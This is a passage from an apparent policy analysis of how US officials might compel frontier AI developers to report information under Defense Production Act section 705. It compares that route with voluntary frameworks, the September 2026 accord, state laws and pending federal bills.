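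In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could commit a taking by disclosing a company's trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Section 705(d) and BIS's rules make such a promise, but with the exception for national defense. The government would argue that the company always knew officials might use that exception. The company could reply that it had to submit the information, unlike a business that discloses secrets to obtain a license. Even if the company won, compensation might not make up for losing its lead over competitors.

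### Challenging a rule

A company can sometimes challenge a disclosure requirement before it receives a subpoena. If BIS revived and finalized the 2024 proposal, a developer could ask a court to set the rule aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law governing how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A win could remove the disclosure duty for every covered company, while a subpoena case directly affects only the company that refused to comply. No one can challenge the proposal itself this way, because it is not a final decision.

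The company could argue that the rule exceeded BIS's authority under the DPA, and under *Loper Bright* the court would decide for itself what the Act means. The company could also argue that BIS had acted arbitrarily, for example by keeping its estimate of 5,000 hours a year without answering the trade associations' evidence that the work would take longer. The second argument might succeed without showing that BIS lacked power over AI developers, in which case BIS could reissue the rule with a better explanation.

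The rulemaking procedure is harder to challenge. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's usual procedural requirements and substitutes its own, which generally include at least 30 days for public comment. BIS allowed exactly 30 days in 2024. The exemption does not cover the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a court could still consider whether the final rule was lawful and reasonable.

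Challenging a one-time survey before BIS tries to enforce it is less certain. A judge might decide that the company should raise its objections only if the government goes to court. The company could respond that it already faces criminal penalties for not answering. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court left open whether the APA or another law would help a company if an agency let penalties build up while refusing to test its order in court. Section 705 has no equivalent of the $100 daily fine the salt companies faced, so a developer would have to rely mainly on the threat of prosecution to show that it needed an early ruling.

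## Choosing between a compulsory survey, a voluntary arrangement and a new law

In late 2026, an official can get some information from AI developers without using section 705. Some developers let the government test models before release, six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and California already collects safety reports. Members of Congress have also proposed a federal reporting law. None of these routes covers everything BIS asked about in 2024, although some provide information that BIS probably could not demand.

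### Early access under the June order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

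JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes government access as starting 30 days before public release. Under the order, the days are instead counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only three days' access would still be within the order's terms.

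This route gives officials access to the model itself, which section 705 probably does not do for unreleased models. Government testers can try their own attacks instead of relying on the developer's summary. But the designation depends on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that is good at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. Officials also learn little from a finished model about who holds copies of its weights, and nothing about the developer's next training run.

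In its client alert *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expected companies to negotiate which materials they would share, who would receive them and how the government would handle trade secrets and model weights. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline without penalty under the order. WilmerHale thought the voluntary terms might later appear in government contracts, which would give agencies an enforceable right to information from the companies that sell to them.

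The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer does not mention reporting, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore neither authorizes nor prevents a section 705 survey.

### What outsiders cannot see

An administration official said the framework was complete by August 1, but the White House declined to publish it or name the participating companies. In its August records request to BIS and the White House science office, Protect Democracy asked for the text, the names of companies that had joined, been invited or been considered, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration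 had launched in July.

Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether participants must hand over their own test results or only let officials run the model. They also cannot tell whether a company can leave partway through a review, or which other agencies receive the findings.

A section 705 survey is only somewhat more open. The statute and BIS's survey rules are public, and in 2024 BIS published its proposed survey topics for comment. But it kept the recipients of its January 2024 survey secret, and the answers to any survey are confidential.

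Developers have more to gain from a compulsory survey than from a voluntary arrangement, because section 705(d) protects only information that the government obtains under section 705. A company that volunteers its test results has to rely on the terms it negotiated and on general trade secret and records law. The June order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These may be as strict as the statute's or stricter, but only the parties know the terms.

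### The September accord

On September 29, the White House and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

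The administration met the signatories on December 3 and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then.

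So the accord should produce a good deal of information for company boards in early 2027, but the published descriptions include no duty to send an audit report to an agency. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also objects that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as a failure.

An audit report would be a good target for a section 705 demand. It already exists, so the company would not have to run new tests, and a judge could easily tell what BIS wanted. If the report had gone only to the board, no other agency would already have it. BIS would still need a defense purpose and should ask only for the parts that serve it, such as findings about tampering or weapons-related capabilities.

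However, companies and auditors might write less candidly if they expected BIS to read what they wrote. Other companies might also hesitate to join a voluntary arrangement if the government had already demanded its records. It would be sensible for BIS to ask for the relevant findings first and use section 705 only if a company refused.

### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies cannot really refuse. Its evidence is mainly the order of events. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI began a staggered release of GPT-5.6 and confirmed that it had limited access at the government's request. CEO Sam Altman called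 this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center concludes that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It accepts that the controls themselves may have been legitimate, and objects largely because the administration acted in secret and without a statute written for the purpose.

The White House, however, contrasted its approach with Biden's "top-down" policy and said it was working "hand-in-hand with American industry", JURIST reported. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust.

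Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have acted because of what one company did, and other companies may have taken their action as a warning. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request changed a release, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed out of fear. The events also concern releasing models more than supplying information, and neither account describes the government punishing a company for not answering a question.

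This kind of pressure has a serious drawback for an official who wants accurate information, because a developer that expects an alarming test result to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to look for one, or to describe it as mildly as it can. A compulsory survey does not remove that incentive, since BIS also administers export controls and could probably use the answers for them. But it is harder for a developer to stay silent in a survey, because the questions are definite and willfully failing to answer is an offense.

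### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was over the company's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the DPA. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called that "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirements.

Title I gives the government two kinds of power. The first, which it uses regularly, is to put its orders ahead of other customers'. In Anthropic's case, this would have given the government faster access to the same product. The second is to make a company accept a contract, or to allocate its goods and services on the government's conditions, and this is much less tested. Rozenshtein found it uncertain whether the law would let the Pentagon demand the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions.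 The government's case would be weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, because that looks more like ordering a new product, and Commerce's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

Neither power is much use for gathering information. A priority order would get officials a released model they could probably buy anyway. If they ordered an unreleased model, the developer could say that it does not supply that model. Officials could not use a production order to learn how the developer protects its weights or which other defense suppliers depend on it. Section 705 covers those questions but gives the government no right to the product, so an agency that wants both the information and the product would need to use both titles and justify each demand separately.

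Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court, as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. BIS could use section 705 similarly, by asking a question informally and mentioning that it could send a compulsory form. This threat would be much milder, because the company knows the maximum penalty and can raise its objections before a judge.

In the end Anthropic did not give way by Hegseth's deadline, and the administration banned it from the Pentagon the same month.

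### Export controls as leverage

The June export controls were a harsher form of pressure. Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to suspend worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy, which cites a court complaint. Commerce later restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed list of trusted partners, then lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the outage lasted 18 days.

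In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government could do this again. The Information reported the interview in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He listed tools ranging from limiting exports of technology that might benefit an adversary to stopping foreign nationals from using the software, according to *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* from the Korean broadcaster SBS News. He also argued that reining in AI companies was the administration's responsibility and promised an urgent response if a real problem arose.

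The Cato Institute suggests that these remarks could amount to jawboning, in which officials use the threat of sanctions to extract an agreement they call voluntary. If "cooperate" includes answering questions, a company has no list of the questions and no way to know when it has answered enough.

Officials can use an export control to get information only indirectly, by lifting the restriction once the company has explained itself. Losing a flagship product for 18 days would cost a frontier developer far more than the fine for ignoring a survey, so the developer would certainly take the threat seriously. But the threat is badly out of proportion to a question such as how many people can copy a model's weights. Rasser's title calls for something between inaction and shutdown, and a questionnaire is an obvious candidate for a government that lacks facts.

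### What state law already collects

California's SB 53 has required safety reports from frontier developers since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers matters such as the security of unreleased weights, according to the National Law Review. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Officials can read these documents without requesting them, but companies will leave out their most sensitive details because the documents are public.

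The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports, including the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and notices of critical safety incidents. According to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?*, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties. The state may share incident reports with the federal government but does not have to, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

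California's definition of an incident is narrow. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it results in harm such as death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it to California, even though it would be among the most important things BIS could learn.

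New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so an official in late 2026 cannot yet rely on it. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all combine transparency duties with incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

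These laws address catastrophic risk, so they provide good information about dangerous capabilities but little about industrial capacity. California, for example, does not require a developer to disclose where its clusters are, what it plans to train next or which defense contractors use its models.

### Federal bills

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create the most extensive federal reporting duty. It uses the same threshold as BIS's 2024 proposal, 10^26 operations, and expressly counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Commerce under secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Unauthorized access to model weights would count as such an incident even if it hurt no one.

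Developers with large revenues and AI spending would also have to send summaries of internal-use risks every three months and pay for an annual audit. Privately held ones would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of the company at any time in the past five years. None of the topics in BIS's 2024 proposal covered the developer's ownership.

The developer could redact what it publishes but would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. This is not quite consistent with the bill's audit provisions, which refer to sending officials a redacted report. At Commerce, only staff with a specific need to know could see the confidential reports, but state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them, which would give considerably more people access.

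The penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe $30 million, while the maximum fine under the DPA itself is $10,000.

None of this will help an official soon. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will die when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which probably helps Trahan's version, although Trump could still veto it. If the bill became law, the under secretary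 would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and the audits would start after about a year.

Other proposals would give Commerce less:

- The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to submit reports to the Commerce secretary.
- Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators tell Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.
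- Senators discussed letting the Commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Those talks had stalled by late September, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.

The Senate idea is the closest to a section 705 demand because an official would ask questions and the company would have to answer them. Its advantage is that the official could ask about public safety without having to connect the questions to national defense.

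### When a compulsory survey is worth sending

| Route | What it yields | From whom | When | Who sees it | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 705 survey | Answers and records with a defense purpose | Anyone BIS selects | By BIS's deadline | BIS, possibly other agencies | Subpoena; fine, up to a year in prison, or both |
| June 2026 framework | Access to unreleased models | Developers that agree | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies; full list unknown | No stated penalty |
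| September 2026 accord | Audits of safety controls | Six signatories | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Company boards | No stated penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents, risk summaries, published frameworks | Frontier developers | 15 days for most incidents; summaries usually quarterly | State officials; the public for some documents | Civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents, published safety protocols | Large developers | 72 hours, once in effect | State officials; the public for some documents | Civil penalties |
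| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incidents, risk summaries, audits, owners | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | 72 hours for incidents; summaries usually quarterly | Commerce, participating states; the public for some documents | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

A survey adds most when the government needs the same industrial facts from many companies at once. For example, officials could not use the other routes to find out how much computing capacity the military could draw on in a crisis. Amazon, which built the largest data center Epoch AI knows of, has not signed the accord, and a cloud provider that trains no frontier model has nothing to report to California. BIS can send Amazon and such a provider the same form it sends to OpenAI.

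A compulsory survey is also useful for collecting facts before any incident or release, such as planned training runs and the number of usable copies of a model's weights. Incident reports under state law would arrive too late for this, and early access to a model comes only after training.

The case for a compulsory survey is clearest when a company refuses to take part in the voluntary arrangements, or lets officials test its model but will not explain how it secured the training run. Section 705 lets the government require an answer without threatening the company's whole business. The company gets a written question, a statutory promise of confidentiality and recourse to a judge if the two sides cannot agree. The administration is evidently not reluctant to use the DPA generally, since it invoked another part of the Act for oil production on October 22, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes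 Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

A survey is a poor choice when officials need to test a model themselves, or when an attack is under way and they need to speak to an engineer within the hour. It can also do some harm to cooperation that is going well, because engineers who talk freely with government testers may stop once their lawyers are drafting formal answers to similar questions. BIS can limit that risk by collecting test results voluntarily as long as that works, and using the compulsory survey for clusters, training plans and defense customers.
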